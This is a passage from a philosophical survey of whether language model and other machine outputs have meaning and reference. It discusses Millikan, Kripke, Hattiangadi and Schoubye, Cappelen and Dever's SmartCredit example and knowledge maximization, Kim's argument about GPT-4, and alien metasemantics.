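The other theory, Ruth Millikan's, covers far more than names. Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it has an effect that is useful to both speaker and hearer. She calls this effect its stabilizing function. The function of the declarative mood, for example, is to give hearers true beliefs. An individual sentence has this function because of its ancestry, even if nobody believes it and no mental state accompanies it. The ants' pattern does not qualify, because the English sentence's function played no part in producing it. A model prints a word because of how people used it before, so Grindrod thinks the word's function helps explain why it appears.

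A bigram model is a simple program that picks each word by looking only at the one before. Grindrod denies that its outputs inherit the meanings of English words, because he thinks its analysis of past usage is too shallow. But a bigram model that prints "Peano" after "Giuseppe" also does so because people used the name that way. If depth of analysis makes the difference, it is unclear how deep the analysis has to be before the words mean anything.

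A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful even though the photocopier intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, attribute to Pepp, and to Lederman and Mahowald, the view that model outputs have a derived meaning like that of a copy. This would apply to every word, including "and" and "not". But a model composes new sentences instead of reproducing an existing text. Lederman and Mahowald answer that models are causally sensitive to intelligibility, that is, to whether someone could understand a text by the conventions of its language.

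Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical proxies for intelligibility. They imagine that the training text came from a community whose language has the grammar and word statistics of English but very different meanings. A model trained on that text would have the same weights and produce the same sentences. This is a good reason to doubt that training is sensitive to meaning as such, but it does not show that the outputs have no inherited meaning. In Putnam's Twin Earth case, duplicate speakers on two planets make the same sounds but refer to different liquids. An externalist would expect the outputs of two identical models with different training histories to differ in reference too.

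### The octopus and the missing intentions

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. In Koch's retelling, the octopus might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly and still not know what the word means, because it has never been on land and cannot connect the word with anything there. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that this is mainly an argument about what a system can learn from text. Inheriting a word's meaning requires less than learning it, so the octopus's "coconut" might apply to coconuts even if the octopus had no idea what they were, just as Putnam's "elm" applied to elms.

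Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own argument is harder to answer this way. They claim that an expression has a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions and other attitudes, and that language models have no such attitudes. They conclude that model outputs are meaningless.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguous words. Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though the audience's reading was more natural. Many other expressions behave similarly. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", "she" and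 "her" could each refer to either woman. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then extend the point to all words. A string of letters means nothing by itself and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. A community's conventions give it one meaning, but something must also connect a particular use of the string to a particular community's conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which variety she is speaking. They allow this intention to be implicit, so speakers need not think about conventions while talking. Sita has such an intention if her thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

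They support the second premise by arguing that a model cannot have even implicit intentions of this kind. Tokens often don't match words or other units of meaning. The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its vectors as standing for language. Training rewards predicting tokens, and a partly random procedure picks each token. They also claim that the string "bat" always gets the same vector, whether the text is about mammals or cricket.

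This last claim is true only of the vector the computation starts with. As Grindrod describes, each layer replaces the vector for a word with a weighted sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where each vⱼ comes from one of the words in the surrounding text. The weights aⱼ add up to 1, and they are larger for words whose vectors match that of "bat" more closely, by a measure the model learns in training. "Bat" therefore ends up with a different vector after a question about flying mammals than after a question about cricket. This shows that a model can have an internal state that separates the two meanings and affects what it prints next. Such a state meets part of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye require of an implicit intention, though it doesn't show that a model has intentions. The network's versatility doesn't prove much either, because training on English produces a particular set of parameters that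 is of no use for proteins.

Logical words such as "and" don't name anything, so no causal chain could connect them to a referent. Piantadosi and Hill have suggested that such words get their meaning from their role in inference. Someone who means conjunction by "and" infers "A and B" from A and B separately, and infers either part from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical switch with two inputs can follow the same pattern, since it passes current only if both inputs are on. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express something. This reply therefore depends on their main argument. If names and predicates do inherit their meanings, the sentences a model joins with "and" already express something.

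Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that model outputs have no meaning but seem meaningful because readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote them. They call what readers give the outputs "ersatz meaning". If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the model replies that a bat can, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading fits the question and is more likely to teach her something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye rely on this practice themselves when they take their figure for the average height of a five-year-old boy, 102 to 109 cm, from ChatGPT.

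If they are right, the outputs have no alien content either. Even a more limited version of their argument, which applies only to ambiguous words, would not imply alien content. When the meaning of "bat" in a sentence is undetermined, both of the possible meanings are ones that people know.

### Whether borrowing a name requires an intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Luke can refer to Peano without any correct belief about him. But they reject a principle they call weak deference, that a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired it by interacting with a community that uses it with that meaning. Kripke had already given a counterexample. If he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would have acquired it from people who used it for the emperor, but he would not be referring to the emperor. Kripke concluded that someone who receives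 a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person he got it from.

The counterexample doesn't show that a speaker needs an intention to defer, because the aardvark's owner also intends to give the name to something else. Koch distinguishes two readings of Kripke's condition. On the first, a speaker must actually intend to refer to the same thing as others do, either by having a particular person in mind or by intending to refer to whomever the others refer to. On the second, the speaker only has to have no intention of using the name differently, which a system without any intentions would automatically satisfy. Koch also asks whether the condition applies when someone first picks up the name or each time they use it. He concludes that reference does not require any intention that models cannot form. Grindrod takes Kripke to require an actual intention, but notes that Kripke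 added the requirement to deal with names that someone reuses for a new object. The second reading would deal with those cases just as well, since a person who reuses a name does intend to use it differently.

The weaker reading, however, implies that a parrot can refer to Peano. A parrot that learned "Peano" from its owner has no contrary intention, and its word goes back to Peano through a chain of uses. Anyone who thinks that models refer to Peano but the parrot does not needs a further condition that models meet and parrots do not. Grindrod's appeal to stored information is one candidate, since the parrot knows nothing about Peano and cannot answer questions about him.

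Mandelkern and Linzen also consider whether a model might have a real but modest intention, the implicit intention to use words as its community does. A small child could have this intention without any notion of reference or community. They leave open whether models have it, but warn against holding models to a higher standard than children. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that such a general intention may determine which language someone is speaking, but not which of the two kinds of bat they mean.

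The user can supply the missing intention for some words. Koch notes that a chatbot may take over a name from the user's message along with the user's reference, though only for that conversation, since most systems do not train on the messages they receive. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar exception for outputs that rely on the user's prompt. If a father asks whether Malik is tall for a five-year-old and the model answers "Malik is quite tall", his question has determined which boy is meant and that he is being compared with other five-year-olds. Grindrod mentions another possible source, Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later conversation can determine what an earlier word referred to. Reading alone is a weaker basis, because two readers can interpret the same output differently and neither has any claim to have fixed what it means.

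The general intention to follow English usage could also come from a model's developers. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that design intention can still give its outputs meaning and truth-value. A company that builds a system to answer questions in English presumably intends the system's words to have their English meanings, though no engineer has any intention about a particular use of "bat".

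So the no-intentions argument succeeds only if every meaningful use of a word requires its own intention in the mind of whatever produces it. Cases of ambiguity make this plausible for some words on some occasions, but not for "Peano" in a sentence about the history of logic, where the name has one well-known candidate referent and nothing suggests another.

### Reference as a profile of abilities

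Causal theories treat reference as a causal link between a word and a thing. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, finds this too simple. Nobody can look into another speaker's mind to check which object a word is attached to. People judge that someone is referring to Paris by whether that person can answer questions, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee proposes that reference consists in a referential profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings and social practices through which speakers converge on a thing or a situation.

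Humans build such profiles partly through perception and memory. Rhee thinks models have neither, but that training turns the traces of human practice in text into stable numerical relations. He concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. Reference then looks like a matter of degree, since a system can have some parts of a profile and lack others. For example, a model can describe the Golden Gate Bridge at length and correct a mistake about its location without ever having stood on it.

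Luke's case is a problem for anyone who wants to replace causal chains with profiles. His profile of Peano is nearly empty and what it contains is wrong, yet he refers to Peano as fully as a historian does. Rhee accepts that a causal chain may connect a word to its referent, so he isn't trying to replace chains. He wants to use profiles to explain how a system selects and combines what it has learned about the referent in a given context. On this view, a model's "Paris" could refer to the same city as ours even if its profile of the city differed from any human's.

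### Whether the sentences have the structure of English

Even if every word keeps its reference, the words might not combine as they do in English. Eklund starts from this possibility when he speculates that models already use an alien language. He builds on a 2021 paper by Gabe Dupre, who works in the tradition of Noam Chomsky. In that tradition, people learn languages with the help of innate structures specific to language, and linguists study competence, the underlying system of rules. Deep learning uses general learning mechanisms to reproduce performance, which is what people say and write. Because performance reflects competence only indirectly, Dupre expects models to handle linguistic tasks differently from humans.

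Eklund suggests that a model's sentences might then have a different structure from the English sentences they resemble, or no linguistic structure at all. They might have only the coordinate-like structure of Rayo's strings. But those strings have ordinary truth conditions, so even if he is right, a model's "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" could still be true in exactly the same circumstances as the English sentence.

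Eklund grants that the most reasonable view may be that the model's sentences have the same semantics as ours. The speculation that their content is alien gets much of its appeal from the cognition-first view, on which alienness depends on how a thinker processes a sentence, and he considers that view shaky. He also points out that model outputs have structure in one clear sense, since whether a string of words is well formed depends on what kinds of expressions it contains.

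Research on what models learn gives further reason for doubt. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, recall that in 2018 McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, an older type of model, learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on clauses. So the earlier failure was not an unavoidable result of learning from strings of words.

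Other researchers study the models' internal activations. They train a small classifier to detect a grammatical property in the activations, or alter the activations and observe whether the output changes accordingly. Grindrod cites 2019 work by Tenney and colleagues, who found that the early model BERT encoded parts of speech, how words group into phrases, and which expressions refer to the same thing. Futrell and Mahowald conclude from a large body of such studies that models represent hierarchical structure of the kinds linguists describe, and that some of these representations carry over from one language to another.

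Their conclusion is contested. Murphy and colleagues argue that models capture statistical regularities but miss fundamental principles of linguistic structure. Bolhuis and colleagues contrast probabilistic models with the recursive system in the human mind. Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can be both probabilistic and recursive, as some formal grammars are. They concede that models sometimes analyse a sentence wrongly and do not always generalise as people do. These failures are evidence against a perfect match with human grammar, but they give little support to Eklund's more radical possibility, because a model that assigns a word to the wrong clause still uses clauses.

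### The state behind the sentence

Inheritance applies only to the sentences a model prints. Grindrod argues that these are meaningful but doubts that the model's internal states are about anything. He considers a theory on which an internal state represents something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that models can meet both conditions, for example when developers train them on people's judgements of whether their answers are true. Grindrod replies that such training is a marginal addition to next-token prediction, which already produces most of what impresses people about models. He argues that prediction alone does not supply the right function, because a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing.

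If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a model's internal states have contents, but the history of the English words does not determine those contents. Luke's message was about Peano even though the description he had in mind fitted Gödel. Likewise, a model's word "elm" may apply to elms because botanists use it for them, while the activations that led to the word respond to some other grouping of trees, or to an unnamed pattern in texts about trees.

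## Removing the human-specific conditions from theories of reference

Some machines that print English have never processed any English text. A bank's credit-scoring network, for example, works on numbers such as incomes, debts and late payments, and the words "high risk" appear on the screen only because an engineer attached them to one of its outputs. The label can't inherit its meaning from training text, because there was none. Cappelen and Dever built much of their 2021 account of machine content around an imaginary system of this kind, SmartCredit. Lucie applies for a loan, her bank feeds her records into SmartCredit, and it outputs "Lucie is high risk". The question is how this output could mean that Lucie is high risk, as the loan officer takes it to.

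Something has to connect the output with credit risk itself. The engineer's choice of English words is not enough, because she could have attached the same words to a program that flags everyone whose surname has more than eight letters, and its output would hardly be about anyone's credit.

### Anchoring a machine's predicate

Cappelen and Dever look for this connection with a method they call anthropocentric abstraction. They take an externalist theory that works well for people and replace each condition that only humans meet with a more general one that machines could meet too. In their 2024 paper, they sketch how this might work for a theory in Davidson's tradition, on which words mean whatever makes best sense of the way a speaker's perceptions lead to actions. A system without senses or limbs can't satisfy that theory as it stands, but it does take in and put out data, so one might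 restate the theory in those terms.

For SmartCredit's predicate they start from Kripke, who extended his account of names to words for kinds, such as "gold" and "tiger". Adapted to "high risk", the account says that a person's use of the predicate applies to the things with a certain property if two conditions hold:

1. Someone anchored the predicate to the property, for instance by encountering examples and intending the word to apply to everything of the same kind.
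2. A chain of speakers leads from that event to the present use, and each of them intended to use the word as the previous speaker did.

SmartCredit meets neither condition. It has never perceived a borrower, it has no intentions, and it didn't pick up the words in conversation.

But for people, the encounter and the intention tie a word to a property, so that the word keeps applying to that property even when speakers have mistaken ideas about it. Cappelen and Dever propose another way to tie a machine's output to a property, which they call AI anchoring. Engineers collect the records of past borrowers, including how their loans turned out. A training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs separate the bad risks from the rest, and the bank uses the network because it does this well. Credit risk has thus shaped how the network applies the label, without any intention on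 the machine's part. The stored weights connect the training with the output about Lucie, much as a chain of speakers connects a baptism with a later use of a name.

The resulting content is familiar. "Lucie is high risk" is true if Lucie is a bad credit risk and false if she isn't, however the network produced it. The network may have used a pattern across forty variables that no banker would recognise. That pattern would explain the output, but "high risk" would still be about credit risk, just as a doctor's word "measles" is about the disease and not the spots she diagnoses it by.

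### Names and predication

The name "Lucie" needs a different treatment because Lucie is a new applicant who was not in the training data. For names, Cappelen and Dever use the theory of mental files. A mental file is a store of information that a person treats as being about one thing, such as everything they have heard about a colleague's sister. On a view that goes back to Gareth Evans, a name attached to the file refers to the dominant causal source of its information.

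Evans wanted to explain cases like that of Madagascar, which Al-Khalfa retells in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*. The name once referred to a part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood what he had heard and used it for the island. He presumably meant to use the name as others did, so a simple causal chain would lead back to the mainland, yet today the name refers to the island. Evans explains this by saying that the island became the main source of what people associated with the name.

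The human-specific condition here is that the file belongs to a mind, which fills it through perception and conversation. If we drop this condition, the bank's record of Lucie can serve as the file. It contains her income, debts and payments, most of which come from her own dealings, and SmartCredit uses them together. Suppose the bank has confused Lucie with another customer of the same name, and nine-tenths of the entries come from that other customer. "Lucie is high risk" would then be about the other customer, even though the bank sends the rejection letter to the first Lucie. The loan officer would misunderstand the output, even though its content would not be alien.

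A name and a predicate don't make a claim on their own. The list "Lucie, high risk" mentions a person and a property, but it doesn't attribute the property to the person. Some philosophers, including Peter Hanks and Scott Soames, hold that thinkers do this by predicating the property of the person. Someone who asserts that Lucie is high risk also commits herself to the claim, and others can expect her to defend it or take it back. SmartCredit performs no mental acts and can't feel bound by anything.

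Cappelen and Dever look for a replacement in the output's purpose. The bank built SmartCredit so that its staff would treat the flagged person as a bad risk, and if many flagged borrowers turn out to be safe, the engineers retrain the system. So the output serves as a claim in the bank's work and can be corrected, in a sense. I find this replacement less convincing than the others. A smoke alarm is also meant to make people act as if there were a fire, and its owner replaces it if it gives too many false alarms, but few would say that the alarm predicates anything of the kitchen.

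### Which property the training picked out

Removing the human conditions creates a problem, because the intention in Kripke's account helped settle what a word refers to. Any set of examples has many properties in common. A person who points at some gold can mean the metal and not the colour, but a training procedure has no intention to pick out one property rather than another. SmartCredit's records also directly show only who defaulted, not who was high risk, and a reckless borrower may get lucky and repay. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that literal meaning requires intentions, could take this as a sign that the abstraction has removed something essential. The abstraction can also easily go too far. If shaping something were enough for reference, a dent in a car door would be about the lamppost that shaped it.

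Cappelen and Dever consider two candidate meanings for SmartCredit's label: "high risk" and "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator". The two differ only on speculators who are safe borrowers. If every speculator in the training records was high risk, both meanings fit the records perfectly, and the training doesn't determine which one the label has.

To decide such cases, they adapt a principle that Timothy Williamson proposed in 2007. Williamson imagines that Emanuel sees a stranger, Celia, standing some way off and forms many opinions about her character and life from her face. The opinions are all false of Celia but happen to be true of Elsie, whom Emanuel has never seen or heard of. If the right interpretation were the one that made most of his statements true, his word "she" would refer to Elsie, which Williamson calls "a descriptive theory of reference gone mad". He suggests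 that interpreters should maximize knowledge instead. Emanuel knows nothing about Elsie, but he knows that Celia is standing in front of him, so "she" refers to Celia. Al-Khalfa notes that the case doesn't yet show that interpreters should maximize knowledge rather than true belief, since Emanuel has no beliefs about Elsie either.

Williamson counts the speaker's knowledge. But SmartCredit may know nothing, and then every interpretation of its outputs would score zero. Cappelen and Dever therefore count the knowledge of the interpreter, the person who uses the output. This fits their later description of AI systems as tools for expanding our knowledge more than as things that have knowledge themselves.

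Suppose SmartCredit flags every bitcoin speculator, whether safe or not, but is otherwise very reliable. It flags 100 applicants this year.

| Applicants flagged | Number | True if the label means "high risk"? | True if it means "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk, not speculators | 90 | yes | yes |
| High-risk speculators | 6 | yes | yes |
| Safe speculators | 4 | no | yes |

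An interpreter who maximized truth would choose the longer meaning, which makes all 100 outputs true. When the loan officer reads "high risk", she believes that the applicant is high risk. For the 90 non-speculators, this belief is true and comes from a reliable source, so we can count it as knowledge. She is wrong about the four safe speculators, and right about the other six only by luck, because SmartCredit would have flagged them whether or not they were high risk. If the label means "high risk", she gains 90 pieces of knowledge by understanding it, whereas if it has the longer meaning, she misunderstands every output and none of her knowledge comes from understanding. The label therefore means "high risk", and SmartCredit is wrong about the four safe speculators.

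This result, which favours the ordinary meaning, depends on the officer's existing habits. If someone told her that the label had the longer meaning, she would know something about all 100 applicants. If she also knew who speculated in bitcoin, she could work out that the other 90 were high risk, so she would lose no knowledge. Maximizing what interpreters could know, rather than what they do know, might therefore favour the longer meaning.

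### When the content drifts

Training can also continue after a bank starts using a system. Cappelen and Dever discuss content that drifts, using the example of a detector of costly defaults. Suppose a bank trains a network to predict defaults and labels its output "high risk", then keeps adjusting the weights according to how much money each loan lost. After some years the network ignores people who are likely to default on small loans and flags only those whose defaults would be expensive, but the label is still "high risk".

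If the original training fixes the content for good, the network now makes many mistakes. If recent training counts for more, as recent information did for "Madagascar", the label has come to mean something like "likely to default expensively", and the staff are misreading it. English can express that new content once somebody notices the change, but nothing in the process would stop the label from shifting to a property nobody has a word for.

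Knowledge maximization seems suited to cases where a name's reference shifts, since people gradually come to know more about the new thing than the old one. Al-Khalfa tests this on a simple model of Marco Polo's use of "Madagascar", in which the name should refer to the mainland when he arrives on the island and to the island when he is eighty. Neither of two ways of counting his knowledge gives this result. Counting the sentences that express knowledge favours the island at both stages, by 6 to 5 at first and 12 to 8 later. Counting the separate known facts that those sentences express favours the mainland at both, by 5 to 2 and then 8 to 5.

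### Problems with counting knowledge

The difficulty also arises with names that keep their reference. Al-Khalfa adapts a case of Kripke's in which a speaker meets Jones at the market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves in the distance and takes him for Jones, so he accepts "Jones is raking leaves". Most philosophers would say that "Jones" still refers to Jones and that the sentence is false unless Jones is raking leaves too. The speaker knows that Jones was at the market, that the man he sees is raking leaves, and that each man is himself. His confusion leads him to accept the following eight sentences, only some of which express knowledge.

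| Sentence the speaker accepts | Knowledge if "Jones" refers to Jones? | Knowledge if "Jones" refers to Smith? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones is Jones | yes | yes |
| This man is this man | yes | yes |
| Jones is this man | no | yes |
| This man is Jones | no | yes |
| Jones is raking leaves | no | yes |
| This man is raking leaves | yes | yes |
| Jones was at the market | yes | no |
| This man was at the market | no | no |
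| Total | 4 | 6 |

Counting sentences makes "Jones" refer to Smith. Counting separate facts corrects this, because the six sentences in the last column express only two facts, while the four in the middle column express four. But counting facts fails if the speaker has another way of talking about Jones, such as "that man", said while remembering the market. He can then express everything he knows about both men whichever of them "Jones" refers to, so the count is a tie. Looking at a whole community doesn't help much. In another of Al-Khalfa's examples, 30 confused speakers out of 100 each learn a hundred facts about the wrong man in a single day, and if we count sentences, this changes what the name means for everybody.

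These examples concern a speaker's knowledge, but similar problems arise for an interpreter's. The loan officer may already know from other documents that Lucie is heavily in debt, and that knowledge can't help determine what SmartCredit's output means. We would have to count only what the officer learns from the output, and then decide whether to count outputs or facts. Cappelen and Dever can avoid some of these problems because they offer the principle mainly as guidance for choosing among theories of reference, a level of inquiry they call meta-metasemantics. On this reading, nobody has to count knowledge word by word. Anchoring gives the label its content, and it is the right condition because labels that get their content that way generally help people know things.

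### Kim's argument that ChatGPT's outputs mean nothing yet

Kim, in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, assumes the interpreter-centred principle and argues from it that present language models do not mean anything. The argument relies on safety, a condition for knowledge that Williamson defends. A belief is safe if the person could not easily have formed a false belief on a similar basis. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a true belief but not a safe one.

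Kim's main example is GPT-4, with evidence from two 2023 studies. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was likely to abandon a correct answer when someone challenged it with an absurdly bad argument. Arkoudas found that it could describe a mathematical theory correctly and then fail badly at simple questions that required applying it. A user who doesn't know where such weaknesses lie could easily have ended up with a false belief, so Kim concludes that even the user's true beliefs aren't safe, and that the user gains no knowledge from the model. Kim thinks the model probably has other weaknesses that nobody has found. If assigning meanings to the outputs adds nothing to anyone's knowledge, the principle gives us no reason to assign them, and the outputs mean nothing until researchers understand the model's performance better. Kim therefore calls for more openness about research on that performance,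 including the results of companies' own studies.

The same reasoning may apply to SmartCredit. The officer doesn't know that it is wrong about speculators, so even her 90 true beliefs about the others may not be safe. If they aren't, neither candidate meaning would give her knowledge.

Much depends on what counts as a similar basis. A user who asks for the capital of France isn't relying on the model in the same way as one who argues with it about a proof. If everything GPT-4 writes counts as a single basis, then everything people say could too, and nobody would learn anything from testimony. Users can also check what they read. Someone who reads in a model's answer that 5009 is prime can do the divisions herself. She then knows that it is prime, partly because she understood the answer as a claim about 5009.

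Even if users gained no knowledge from the outputs, that wouldn't show the outputs were meaningless. Every interpretation would yield no knowledge, so the principle couldn't choose between them. Kim needs the further premise that an output means something only if some interpretation of it yields knowledge. That premise oddly implies that a study could give GPT-4's outputs meaning by telling users where the model was reliable, without changing the model or its outputs. If the principle only guides the choice between theories, as Cappelen and Dever intend, an unreliable system's outputs can still have content, which they need in order to be false. The studies also describe one model as it was in 2023, so extending the conclusion to later models would require new tests.

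### Whether the method hides alien content

A different criticism concerns the programme's starting point. In his *Philosophical Quarterly* review of Cappelen and Dever's book, Nikhil Mahant describes their "essential premise" as the claim that outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Cappelen and Dever then ask how the outputs come to have those contents. If the appearance is misleading, they are explaining something that isn't true.

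The programme has a partial answer to this, because outputs can fail to meet its conditions. In the cases of the confused bank record and the drifting label, an output doesn't mean what it seems to mean. Cappelen and Dever's later warning about GPT-3's English grammar also applies to SmartCredit's label.

The worry about knowledge maximization is harder to answer. People can't learn anything from a content they are unable to grasp, so knowledge maximization will favour a human content over an alien one even if the alien one fits the system's behaviour better. Suppose the data-mining system that looks for the cause of falling lifespans produces a label that fits some alien factor in every case and fits "has a certain infection" in 95 cases out of 100. Doctors would learn a good deal by reading the label as "infection", but nothing they could understand from being told only that it stood for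 the alien factor. The label would therefore mean "infection", and the other five cases would count as the system's mistakes, even though they might have shown the doctors what they were missing.

Cappelen and Dever now distinguish between two uses of AI. People build some systems to answer questions they have already formulated, such as whether a bird is a duck or a goose, or whether a tumour is malignant. Such a system is useful only if its contents are ours, so a preference for human contents seems appropriate. The data-mining system may have to go beyond the questions people know how to ask, and the preference would hinder that. But a system's purpose doesn't guarantee its content, since a network built to find malignant tumours might have learned to detect some other property that usually goes with malignancy.

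One could also revise the principle to count what people would know if they learned new concepts. The alien factor could then qualify as a meaning, since doctors who mastered it would understand all 100 cases. But "bitcoin speculator or high-risk non-speculator" could qualify too, because a loan officer could learn that concept in a minute and would then know something about every applicant SmartCredit flagged. To include the alien factor but exclude that combined concept, the principle would have to consider the value of knowledge as well as its amount. If value depended on what people already care about, the principle would again favor human concepts.

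The principle also affects how far shared concepts can justify trust. The summary of the book by Cappelen and Dever suggests that if AI systems can share our concepts, that helps justify relying on them in matters such as creditworthiness, cancer and the identification of combatants. But if a label has a human content because that reading gives people the most knowledge, we have to know how reliable the system is before we can tell what the label means. The bank couldn't treat the label "high risk" as a reason to trust SmartCredit without first checking whether the people it flags really are bad risks.

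## Whether machine meaning could be fixed by facts of a different kind

SmartCredit's label gets its meaning roughly the way "gold" does, but some machines may be too unlike people for any adaptation of Kripke's theory to work. Even the definition of metasemantics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* mentions only "some person or group" as the source of meaning. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever ask whether facts of an entirely different kind could give a machine's outputs meaning.

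### Why the facts that fix meaning might vary

They first argue that metasemantic facts are contingent, meaning they could have been otherwise. The best-known arguments for externalism rely on how people happen to behave, although philosophers often discuss it as if it must be true of every language or of none. For example, English speakers judge that "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of the chain of uses, even if a speaker's beliefs fit someone else better, and Burge's patient accepts his doctor's correction about arthritis.

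A community could use "Aristotle" for whoever best fits the speaker's own beliefs. A patient there who hears that arthritis affects only joints might reply that his word also covers ailments in the thigh. The externalist arguments would fail for this language, and an internalist theory would fit it. Cappelen and Dever add that these habits might make the internalist theory true of the language, or might only be evidence that it is true. If they make it true, then facts about the speakers determine whether their surroundings affect what their words mean, which looks like internalism about which theory of meaning applies.

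Cappelen and Dever list four ways in which the relevant facts might vary:

- **By word.** A causal chain might fix what "Aristotle" refers to, while the inferences people draw fix the meaning of "and".
- **By syntactic position.** The causal chain might be all that matters in "Aristotle was fond of dogs", but Sam's way of thinking about Aristotle might matter too in "Sam believes that Aristotle was fond of dogs".
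- **By language.** Meanings in English might have a different source from meanings in the programming language C++, where a technical standard could do the work.
- **By speaker.** One person's "that" might refer to whatever she intends, and another person's to whatever makes the conversation hang together.

There is some evidence that what determines reference can vary even for a single word. Nowak and Michaelson (2021), in *Meta-Metasemantics, or the Quest for the One True Metasemantics*, describe a man who points behind him, without looking, at the place where a portrait of his horse usually hangs. Someone has replaced it with a portrait of a different horse. When he says "That is a portrait of my steed", he seems to say something false about the new picture, so his gesture appears to determine what "that" refers to. But when a player in a shell game waves vaguely at the shells and says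 "that one", bystanders who want to know which shell to turn over will ask her, as if her intention determined the reference. Nowak and Michaelson suspect that no single rule fits all our judgements about such cases, and they favour pluralism. Pluralism about "that" makes variation more plausible, but gestures and intentions are both familiar facts about people, so it doesn't show that anything wholly unfamiliar could give a word its meaning.

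Eklund thinks that Cappelen and Dever overstate how contingent externalism is. He grants that a community could use "water" for anything that fits a certain description, so that their word would be true of XYZ on Twin Earth. But externalism could still be a necessary truth, because perhaps no creature can have thoughts or meaningful symbols without the right relations to its environment. Once it has those relations, internal facts might determine which of its words have the same meaning. On this view, every language depends on some external facts, but which facts those are can vary.

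This allows machines to differ from people, since the meaning of a machine's outputs could depend on its surroundings in a different way. But it rules out a machine whose outputs get their meaning entirely from what happens inside it.

### What the extraction of training text could explain

In Paul Grice's theory, an utterance's meaning depends on what the speaker intends to communicate. If a language model has no intentions, a follower of Grice might turn to its programmers' intentions instead. Cappelen and Dever adapted theories in this way in their book, but they now accept that a single theory might not cover both people and machines. They compare this with pain, where the facts that make a state pain may differ between humans and Martians.

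Cappelen and Dever illustrate an alien metasemantics with GPT-3 and the web archive Common Crawl. GPT-3's sentences look like English, but they argue that we need not conclude that the conventions of English determine what those sentences mean. The archive shaped the model's weights, so Common Crawl's methods of extracting and storing text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white", "perhaps in some way we can't fully comprehend".

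Extraction does influence a model's outputs, but that isn't enough to determine what they mean. Suppose an archive's software deleted all photograph captions. A model trained on the remaining text would have seen fewer sentences about how snow looks, and it might print "snow is white" less often. Similarly, an editor who cuts the last paragraph of every news report changes which sentences appear in the paper, but not what "snow" means in it. Anyone who thinks extraction does more has to explain how, for instance by saying why "snow is white" would be true in different circumstances if the archive had kept the captions. Cappelen and Dever offer the case only as a possibility and don't attempt such an explanation, without which it is a stipulation.

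They illustrate the danger with a pet rock. Alex announces that his rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, and belongs to no chain of uses. Alex replies that those are the sources of meaning for humans, whereas a rock's meaning depends on the position of its quartz crystals, and this rock has a cluster on the upper left. His reply has the same form as the suggestion about Common Crawl, and it is plainly unconvincing. Anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics therefore has to show that the facts it appeals to can determine meaning at all.

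Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what kind of thing content is, and they compare it with a recession. In a modern economy, high unemployment and stagnant wages might be among the facts that make something a recession. Creatures with no banks, jobs or money could have recessions too, but not just anything about them would count. If they all needed haircuts, that wouldn't be a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so we should look for whatever growth consists in for them. If they barter, a change in how they barter might be a recession.

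Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, the facts that fix it must explain why different sentences are true in different circumstances. Facts about humans can do this. For example, people react differently to snow and to rain, and a theory can derive different truth conditions from those reactions. The arrangement of crystals in a rock can't explain such differences.

Extracting training text also does badly on this test. The same software handled "snow is white" and "grass is green", so explaining why the two sentences have different truth conditions also requires facts about how the people who wrote the archived pages used the words. Extraction could still play a smaller part by selecting which uses reach the model. If an archive kept only pages about skiing, a model trained on it might always mean snow by "powder", and never face powder or gunpowder. But that meaning would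 be a familiar one, and most of the facts that fixed it would be familiar too.

The test also depends on a machine's contents having truth conditions, as Cappelen and Dever acknowledge. If a system applied strange predicates to ordinary objects, its sentences would still have truth conditions, so the test would work. But if a machine's contents were so alien that they had none, we couldn't use the test to recognise what fixes those contents.

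### Meta-metasemantics

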